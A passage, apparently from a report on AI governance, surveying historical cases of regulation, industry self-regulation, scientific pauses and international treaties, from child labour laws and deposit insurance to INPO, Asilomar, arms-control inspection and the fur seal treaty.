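American states also had to consider competition from one another. Only 24 had a minimum age for manufacturing workers by 1900, and most of the South had none, according to the economic historian Robert Whaples. Northern mill owners complained that stricter laws at home would send business south. The Supreme Court struck down a 1916 federal child labor law and its replacement, and a lasting national limit came only in 1938. By then, according to *Child Labor* on History.com, machines had taken over many of the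 children's repetitive tasks, so the law met less resistance and there was less child labor left to eliminate.

British factory inspectors helped preserve the rules they enforced by showing that industry could operate under them. Bruce told the Commons that he knew of no MP who had opposed the original acts and still opposed them. Hansard records that manufacturers had even petitioned in 1863 for higher pay for assistant inspectors. But support can fade when the harm is no longer familiar. People's World's *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* (2026) counted 13 American states with bills to weaken their rules that year, including four that had passed them. CSG Midwest's *Child Labor Laws Revisited* (2026) found that states in its region were loosening some rules while adding others, such as safeguards for children who appear in video blogs.

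### Why banks race and depositors run

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It keeps 10 in cash and has lent out 90, which borrowers will repay over several years. If it had to sell those loans today, it would get 60, so it could pay only 70. Depositors who wait will get their money if the others wait too. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank will pay the first 70 claimed and nothing after that. Depositors are therefore in an assurance game, and a rumour can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig formalised this logic in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

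About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The Banking Act of 1933 created federal deposit insurance, which removed most depositors' reason to join a bank run, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934.

Deposit insurance can push banks to compete by taking more risk. If a careful bank pays savers 3% and a reckless one pays 5% by making riskier loans, an insured saver loses nothing by choosing the reckless bank. The careful bank must then take more risk or lose deposits. The Banking Act of 1933 limited this competition by banning interest on current accounts and letting regulators cap interest on savings. It also separated ordinary banking from issuing and dealing in securities. Examiners read banks' loan files and could order changes. Older laws kept many banks from opening branches in other states.

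Few banks failed in the next four decades, and after the Second World War usually fewer than ten insured banks failed each year. It is hard to tell how much the rules contributed, because the economy was also growing, interest rates were fairly stable, and many bankers remembered the Depression. Canada had no deposit insurance until 1967, yet none of its banks failed in the Depression, probably because they were large and had branches across the country. American restrictions on branches had left thousands of small banks each dependent on one town or one crop.

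Researchers have also questioned the reasons for particular rules. George Benston (1964) found little evidence that banks paying more for deposits had made riskier investments before the ban. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994), by Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan, found that securities issued by banks before the 1933 separation had defaulted less often than those issued by independent firms. Savers also earned less during the quiet period than they would have in an open market.

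### How the bank rules loosened

Inflation in the 1970s pushed market interest rates far above the caps. Savers moved their money into money-market funds, which worked much like bank accounts but had no rate cap or insurance. Banks and savings institutions pressed for relief from the caps, and in 1980 Congress began to phase them out while raising the insured amount from $40,000 to $100,000. Savings institutions that were nearly bankrupt could then attract insured money with high rates and gamble it on property. The owners kept any profit, and the insurer paid for the losses. More than a thousand of these institutions failed between 1986 and 1995, at a cost to taxpayers of about $124 billion.

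Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that protection from competition had made banking licences valuable, so owners had been careful not to lose them. He found that banks with less market power held less capital against losses and paid more to borrow. But Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan (1998) found that banks' costs and loan losses fell after states let banks open more branches. This competition let efficient banks take over from badly run ones, whereas competing for insured deposits rewarded banks for hiding risk.

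Congress ended the separation of banking from securities in 1999. Citicorp had merged the year before with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a securities firm, and the old law would soon have forced the merged company to sell some of its businesses. There is little evidence that the repeal caused the crisis of 2008, though people often blame it. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had never combined the two businesses, and a bank could have made bad mortgage loans under the old law. Much of the trouble came from firms that borrowed short-term and lent long-term, as banks do, but without deposit insurance or the same supervision. When Lehman failed, investors rushed to withdraw their money from money-market funds.

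Lobbying did play some part. Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel found in *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012) that lenders who lobbied on mortgage rules made riskier loans before the crisis and did worse during it. This doesn't show that lobbying caused the losses, because reckless lenders may have had more reason to lobby for loose rules.

Congress tightened bank supervision in 2010. In 2018 it raised the threshold at which the strictest rules applied automatically from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank had asked for a higher threshold in 2015. The bank grew to about $209 billion in assets and failed in March 2023, after customers whose deposits mostly exceeded the insurance limit tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day.

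### Whether cheaper flights were more dangerous

Airline passengers can compare fares easily, but they can't see whether a mechanic has replaced a worn part. Price competition might therefore reward an airline for skimping on maintenance or pilot training. From 1938, a U.S. federal board controlled fares and routes, which kept this temptation small for forty years. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended that control in stages but left safety regulation in place. An airline still needed an operating certificate, approved aircraft and licensed pilots, and federal inspectors could ground it.

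Accident investigators also work separately from the officials who write the rules, so they can criticise those officials. Their main task is to find causes, and their reports go to every airline, so one airline can learn from another's crash. Near misses are harder to investigate because often only the crew knows about them. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a hill, killing 92 people. A United crew had narrowly missed the same hill six weeks earlier and told their own company, but the warning never reached TWA.

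The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots distrusted it because the same agency could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports, and it removes names from them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though not after an accident or a crime.

Fatal accident rates kept falling after 1978. This rules out a large collapse in safety, but jet engines and navigation were also improving, so competition could still have made flying less safe than it would otherwise have been. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that they had more accidents after less profitable years, especially the smaller airlines. Comparing each airline with itself helps control for lasting differences, such as the terrain on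 its routes, but something else that changes over time, such as poor management, could both reduce profits and cause accidents.

Deregulation also raised worries about the safety of new airlines. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found in *Airline Safety* (1989) that flying had become safer overall since deregulation, but that the jet airlines founded since then had a considerably worse safety record than the established ones. Fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change such a comparison. In 1989, Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, who also looked at other measures of safety, found no clear difference between new and established airlines.

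These results are consistent if competition puts pressure on weak airlines while inspectors and the fear of losing customers restrain most airlines. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that an airline's share price fell after a crash that was its own fault, but not noticeably after other crashes. As in Tsoy's model of AI suppliers, safety is more profitable for a firm when customers can tell whose product failed. Deposit insurance gave bank customers less reason to care whether their bank was safe, and Victorian customers couldn't tell by looking at a plate how old the child who carried it had been.

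### Who gains from regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep out new firms or fix prices, which companies struggle to do alone. Suppose a rule raises fares so that five airlines gain $40 million each, while 50 million passengers lose $5 each. The passengers' total loss of $250 million exceeds the airlines' gain of $200 million, but no passenger will spend a week fighting over $5. Five airlines can also coordinate much more easily than 50 million passengers, who face a collective-action problem.

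Large firms may also want a costly rule because it costs their smaller rivals more per unit sold. If every pottery must spend £100,000 a year on compliance, one that sells a million plates pays 10 pence a plate, and one that sells 20,000 pays £5. David Sacks has criticised Amodei's proposals for AI on similar grounds.

In *Factory Regulation* (1977), Howard Marvel argued that the 1833 factory act benefited owners of steam-powered mills in the towns because its limits on working hours fell harder on water-powered rivals, which had to run long hours when the rivers were high enough. The American results in *The impact of progressive era labor regulations on annual earnings and employment* (2025) were also consistent with some benefit to employers. A benefit to employers does not prove that they wrote the rules, and the children in the mills benefited too.

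The airline fare board fits Stigler's theory best. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and approved none. Within California, where the board had no control, travellers paid about half as much as on similar routes elsewhere. But Congress abolished the controls even though most large airlines wanted to keep them. Economists and consumer advocates had publicised the California fares, which showed how much the controls cost travellers. Deposit insurance also counts against the idea that the biggest firms get their way, since large banks fought it in 1933 and many small ones wanted it.

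Firms can also capture a regulator by persuading it to demand less of them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, compared federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy explained more of the difference, so an honest official may be lenient because a bank's troubles would hurt people nearby.

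Boeing's 737 MAX shows how competition and dependence on a company's expertise can weaken safety regulation. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus, and it updated an old design so that airlines could avoid expensive retraining. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. New flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, but the FAA had also left itself with too few staff of its own to notice the deception.

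Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that critics often allege capture on too little evidence. They want proof that a policy departs from the public interest and that the industry pushed it there. The ban on new airlines is a strong case of capture by that test, while the potters' petition is a weak one, even if some of the 26 firms hoped to hurt their rivals.

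### How long reform took

| Reform | Counting from | Law or scheme in place | Years | Disaster just before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected limits in British textile mills | First act, 1802 | 1833 | 31 | No single one |
| Limits on child labour in potteries | First inquiry, 1840 | 1864 | 24 | No |
| Lasting US federal limits on child labour | First federal act, 1916 | 1938 | 22 | The Depression |
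| US federal deposit insurance | First bill in Congress, 1886 | 1933 | 47 | Thousands of bank failures |
| A single US aviation agency | Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 1958 | 2 | Yes, 128 deaths |
| Confidential reports by pilots | Crash near Washington, 1974 | 1976 | Under 2 | Yes, 92 deaths |

The two aviation reforms look fast partly because they are timed from a crash. Experts had warned about crowded skies for years before two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Congress had also regulated aviation since 1926, when the industry asked for federal licensing because passengers' fear of flying was hurting business.

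Children in the potteries waited more than twenty years for legal protection after officials first learned of their working conditions. *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840* had recorded the children's hours in their own words, and Bruce told MPs that the second inquiry reached much the same conclusions as the first. Lung disease killed potters one at a time, mostly in middle age, so there was no sudden cluster of deaths to force Parliament to act. Parliament passed the law about a year after the second report reached the Home Secretary in June 1863, a date that Hansard confirms.

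## Voluntary restraint by industries and scientists

The 26 pottery firms told the government that no agreement among manufacturers could stop the harm to the children in their factories. Two American industries later tried such agreements after disasters, partly to avoid stricter laws. Nuclear power companies began inspecting one another after the accident at Three Mile Island, and chemical companies adopted a code of conduct after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The nuclear companies seem to have done much better.

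### How nuclear operators police one another

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency cooling water, but they realised what was wrong in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had warned the operators there about the Ohio incident, so they made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

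The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. INPO collects reports of such incidents and sends them to every plant. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, judge each plant against the best in the industry, not just the legal minimum. INPO's members have always included every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States, according to its chapter of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

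James Ellis, who used to run INPO, says it holds plants to account through, among other things, the grade it gives each plant, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year in which chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. Ranking last in front of other chief executives is harder for an executive to ignore than a critical memo from the company's own engineers.

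A bad grade also costs a utility money, because INPO's findings affect what it pays to insure its plants against damage. The utilities jointly own the insurer, so they share its losses. If 20 utilities shared losses equally and an accident cost the insurer $1 billion, each would lose $50 million, and the 19 that did nothing wrong would lose $950 million between them.

The blogger Jack Devanney points to a federal law that makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident does more harm to the public than the plant's own insurance covers. He argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were insuring one another. But in 1979 the law limited the contribution to $5 million per reactor, so the owners were probably more afraid that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his history of the period, *Hostages of Each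 Other* (1994), after this sense of shared danger.

INPO also has the backing of the regulator, the NRC, which can take away a plant's licence and keeps full-time inspectors at every plant. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules and the company doesn't report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its leaders were to blame, and the chairman and president both left in 1988.

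American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began.

| Measure | 1980 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 56% | About 92% in 2024 |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, median plant | About 7 | Usually 0 since the late 1990s |
| Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor, in person-rem | About 790 | 88 in 2008 |

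The 2008 dose comes from figures in a report by the consultancy StoneTurn, which also found that temporary workers received about 2.5 times the average dose of permanent staff. Progress has not been completely steady. INPO reports that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because all the operators joined, leaving researchers no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and the operators gained experience. Competition helped too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that output rose by about 10% at plants whose owners began selling electricity in open markets, and Catherine Hausman (2014) found no sign that safety at such plants got worse. But emergency shutdowns had already fallen steeply in the 1980s, before those markets opened.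 Wolak and Taylor compared nuclear power with finance and attributed part of the nuclear industry's greater success in managing risk to INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives.

Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented another near-disaster at Davis-Besse. In autumn 2001 NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion there to prepare an order to close the plant. As SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts, senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's profits. In February 2002 workers found a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential so that staff will speak frankly to its inspectors, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check how well INPO does its job.

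### The chemical industry's code of conduct

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded to Bhopal and other accidents with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

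The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The remark appears in Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

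Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began, though the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. Few companies joined or left during the study, which provided little data for that comparison. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could report a large fall in its own pollution even if the programme had no effect.

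Companies chose whether to join, so comparing members with non-members is difficult. If dirty companies join because they most need a better reputation, the programme will look less effective than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of its methods uses companies with several plants. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana then joins too, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Researchers can compare plants like that one with similar plants outside the programme, as long as Dow doesn't also transfer cleaner methods from New Jersey to Louisiana.

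They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, put the increase in air pollution relative to a plant's size at 7 to 9% in some versions of the analysis and found no clear difference in others. The draft also reports that between 1990 and 2000 this measure fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members. The case against Responsible Care therefore depends on the researchers' adjustments for the kinds of plants and companies that joined.

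Responsible Care did better on accidents. Using much the same data, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. These results fit the expectation that a code that only offers advice should work better against accidents than against pollution. Managers have good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions, which wreck the company's own plant and injure its own workers, but less reason to follow advice on reducing fumes, which mostly harm other people.

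### What outside inspectors changed

Activists showed that the chemical companies' own reports could not be relied on to show whether they kept their promises. In 1992 a public interest group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies the companies had promised to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced visits by other companies in 1996, but when the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) explain in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that these visits were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations.

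The association approved certification by independent auditors in 2002 and required it from 2005. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders said it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

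Later studies found little effect from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants before and after the change, and found no clear difference in how members' and non-members' emissions changed. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents either. Auditors certified that a company had the right management system, which does not in itself limit emissions.

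The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits. It also reports that members' sulphur emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017, while their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, though more plants were reporting those pollutants by then. These figures don't establish whether the programme reduced emissions, partly because they include no comparison with companies outside it.

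### Why the nuclear operators did better

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Every operator (22 companies now) | About 160 of roughly 1,500 companies in 1996 |
| Who checked performance | INPO and staff from other plants | Mainly the company itself |
| What happened to a poor performer | Embarrassment among peers and dearer insurance | Offers of help |
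| What stood behind the scheme | A regulator that could close the plant | The threat of expulsion, which nobody had carried out |

Shared blame alone can't explain the difference, because the public also blamed the whole chemical industry for Bhopal. But chemical companies had no reliable way to find out how careless a competitor was, and no way to make it change. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members' reputation through publicity without reducing their pollution.

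In 1979 most of the nuclear companies were local monopolies whose prices the state controlled, another advantage that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. A company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less, so it could share what it learned with the others with little risk to its business. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers.

Officials considered copying INPO for offshore oil after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. A co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The commission also advised the oil industry to keep its safety body separate from its main lobbying group. The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside that group in 2011.

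### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying the new DNA might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer. Berg had already put off one of his own experiments after a colleague objected. The group had no power to enforce its request, but nobody is known to have ignored it.

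The full pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 more than a hundred scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines based on these proposals, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants.

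The scientists also wanted to keep control of their work. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* reports that many feared "heavy legislation" from Congress if they failed to agree. One thought the guidelines were "probably the fastest route towards the science we know". Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly, as a matter of keeping bacteria inside the laboratory, which biologists could claim to understand best. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, although the public had at least as much right as biologists to decide about those.

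A narrow agenda did allow an agreement in four days. The rules also constrained the people who wrote them, whatever their motives. But some members of the public wanted a say in the laboratory risks as well. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had examined the guidelines. The residents accepted the guidelines in early 1977 with some additions. The dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the NIH later relaxed its rules.

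### Editing human embryos

If a doctor edits the genes of an embryo that becomes a child, the child may pass the changes on to later generations. Organisers of an international summit in December 2015 said it would be irresponsible to do this until it was safe and had broad public support. Many countries already had laws against it. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with exceptions.

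In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that, despite other scientists' calls for restraint, he had edited human embryos in an attempt to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy but had said nothing publicly. Other scientists condemned him, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

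The norm did not stop one determined scientist with a small team, but it may have discouraged others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced similar plans in 2019. Russia's health ministry called them premature, and no birth is known to have followed. In March 2019 Berg joined scientists from seven countries in calling for a fixed period in which no country would allow such births, after which each could decide openly whether to continue the ban.

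Money is now putting more pressure on this norm. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and promised not to go ahead unless its research showed that it could be. The same year, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members could lose public trust in their own treatments if someone else's experiment went wrong, much as one nuclear operator could suffer for another's accident.

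### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might not be able to eat it. It could then spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for the attempt.

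Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the work. Her decision is better evidence of sincerity than a warning from someone with nothing to lose, though she gave up a distant research goal and not a profitable product. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop when the last step would be easy.

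Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which earlier steps toward a mirror cell should also be off limits. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 group did not ask for a ban on them. Some chemists worry that broad restrictions would stop harmless research. Stopping too early would mean losing medicines that pose no danger, but if researchers wait until someone has nearly built a mirror cell, the last steps may be easy to take in secret.

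### The pauses that people remember

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments that might lead to an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its results, and others soon published theirs. American physicists did not agree to hold back such papers until 1940. Szilard's failed appeal is much less famous than Asilomar, and many other failed appeals have probably left no record.

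Restraint can look easier than it is when historians write about successes more often than failures. Suppose scientists attempt 40 pauses and 10 hold. If historians write about eight of the successes and only three of the failures, a reader will conclude that eight pauses in 11 worked, when the true figure is one in four. The record may also be biased in the other direction, because a scientist who quietly abandons a dangerous experiment leaves little for historians to find.

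Policy studies can repeat the first bias by choosing cases that are already famous. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, selected genetic engineering and three other technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them as models for AI. This is a sensible way to test those people's arguments, but we cannot use it to estimate how often restraint works.

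The scientists who stopped in 1974 also had little money at stake. No company yet sold anything made with recombinant DNA, and Genentech, the first major company in the field, opened in 1976. By 1977 a valuable product was in sight, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the gene for insulin. The team broke the NIH's rules within a year of their publication by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the agency had not yet certified as safe. It later destroyed the material and repeated the work under the rules.

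## Agreements between rival states

The NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA by withholding grants, but nobody has that kind of power over a government. A state can usually leave a treaty after giving notice, and if it cheats, the other members have to punish it themselves, which often does some harm to their own trade or security.

### How often treaties work

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every statistical study of a treaty among three or more countries. They went through 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 such studies, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to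 combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?* in Nautilus.

Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance generally achieved what their members intended, but they found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

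Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they included penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups of countries also seemed to do better. The effects were largest when researchers measured them soon after signing, so Poirier thinks the negotiations may change behaviour more than the law that follows.

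The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed these comparisons by field, type of enforcement and number of countries. But the team combined the studies using z-statistics, which are estimated effects divided by their uncertainty. These show how confident a researcher can be that a treaty had some effect, not how large it was. A field with few good studies can also show no measurable effect even if some of its treaties work.

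States also choose which treaties to join, so a treaty's members may behave better than other countries even if the treaty has no effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), by Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins, acknowledges this problem but argues that a treaty can attract well-behaved states and still hold them to their promises. The same doubt applies to the result on penalties, because governments may accept penalties most readily when they don't expect to incur any.

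Hoffman and colleagues left out treaties between two countries, which include most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. For those agreements, we have to rely on case histories.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

Rival states could often save money by agreeing to arm less. If each gives up a hundred tanks, neither is weaker against the other. Yet such agreements are uncommon, and military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds this explanation incomplete, because a state could prove it was complying by letting inspectors in. The paper argues that states refuse inspections because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as where a base is badly defended.

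Suppose a country would gain 3 by building a banned missile in secret, but would lose 2 if its rival caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 60%. To reach 60%, inspectors must visit missile bases, and the more they see, the easier a surprise attack becomes. Suppose also that by the time inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the rival would know enough to profit from an attack. Then any access that deters cheating also makes an attack profitable. So both sides keep arming, although both would prefer not to.

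Rivals could escape this problem in two ways. If spies and satellites alone give a 60% chance of detection, neither state needs to admit inspectors. Or someone may invent a method of inspection that reveals less about everything other than violations. If inspectors can then reach a 70% chance of detection before they learn too much, any level of access that gives a chance between 60% and 70% will do. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection reveals nothing but violations, two rivals can always make a deal, however tempting cheating is, because they can add inspectors until cheating is hopeless. Gan's model of an AI pause leaves out the danger that inspectors learn too much, so monitoring only uses up resources.

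The United States and the Soviet Union used both solutions during the Cold War. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos from space. The missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were harder to count because they travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections, with a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

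Inspectors also had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened if Iraq could have opened itself to inspectors without endangering Saddam,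 though that is hard to know, since some American officials had other reasons to want him gone.

The three settings studied (Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem is therefore common, but this figure doesn't show how many agreements the problem prevented.

Detecting a violation also does little good if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after the other side has stopped, in order to protect the negotiating process.

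### Fur seals and whales

Fur seals in the North Pacific breed on a few islands and spend the rest of the year at sea. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Russia owned the main islands. The Americans killed mostly young males there, which the herd could spare because one male mates with dozens of females. Canadian and later Japanese crews hunted seals in the open ocean, where they could not tell males from females. *The Fur Seals Convention* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1912) reports that 50% to 85% of the seals they took were female. When they killed a pregnant female with a pup on shore, the herd lost the mother, her unborn pup and the pup on shore.

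In 1894 crews at sea took nearly 62,000 skins from the Alaskan herd. By 1911 their catch had fallen to about 12,700, and the American catch on land had fallen from 100,000 a year to about 12,000. The committee blamed the crews at sea, but the American quota may also have been too high. Shirnina explains in *The Fur Seals of Early American Alaska* that officials based the quota on an estimate of 4.7 million seals, whereas later biologists put the number at about one million.

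An international tribunal made the first attempt at a solution in 1893. Its rules closed the hunt for part of the year and banned it within 60 miles of the American islands, although the seals usually went three times that far to feed. Japan was not a party, so its ships could ignore the rules. In 1897 the United States forbade its own citizens to hunt seals at sea, and the Japanese fleet then grew to at least 30 ships.

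In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) agreed to end sealing at sea. In return, the United States and Russia would each give Canada 15% of the skins they took on land and Japan another 15%. American officials calculated that a recovering herd could supply 262,000 skins over 15 years, worth about $9.2 million. A 15% share would be worth nearly $1.4 million, and neither Canada nor Japan would have to pay for ships or crews to earn it. The United States also gave each of them $200,000 in advance.

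The four countries closed their markets to skins taken at sea, so a ship flying another flag had nowhere good to sell its catch. In *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, a set of slides for a talk, Barrett says the treaty succeeded partly because it deterred newcomers in this way and redistributed the catch. Barrett is also the economist whose climate games tested what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins.

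The seal herd grew from about 216,000 in 1912 to well over a million by the 1940s. The House committee had warned that Canada and Japan would return to sealing at sea if it earned them more than their shares under the treaty. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in October 1940, and the treaty ended a year later. In 1957 the same four countries restored the ban on sealing at sea.

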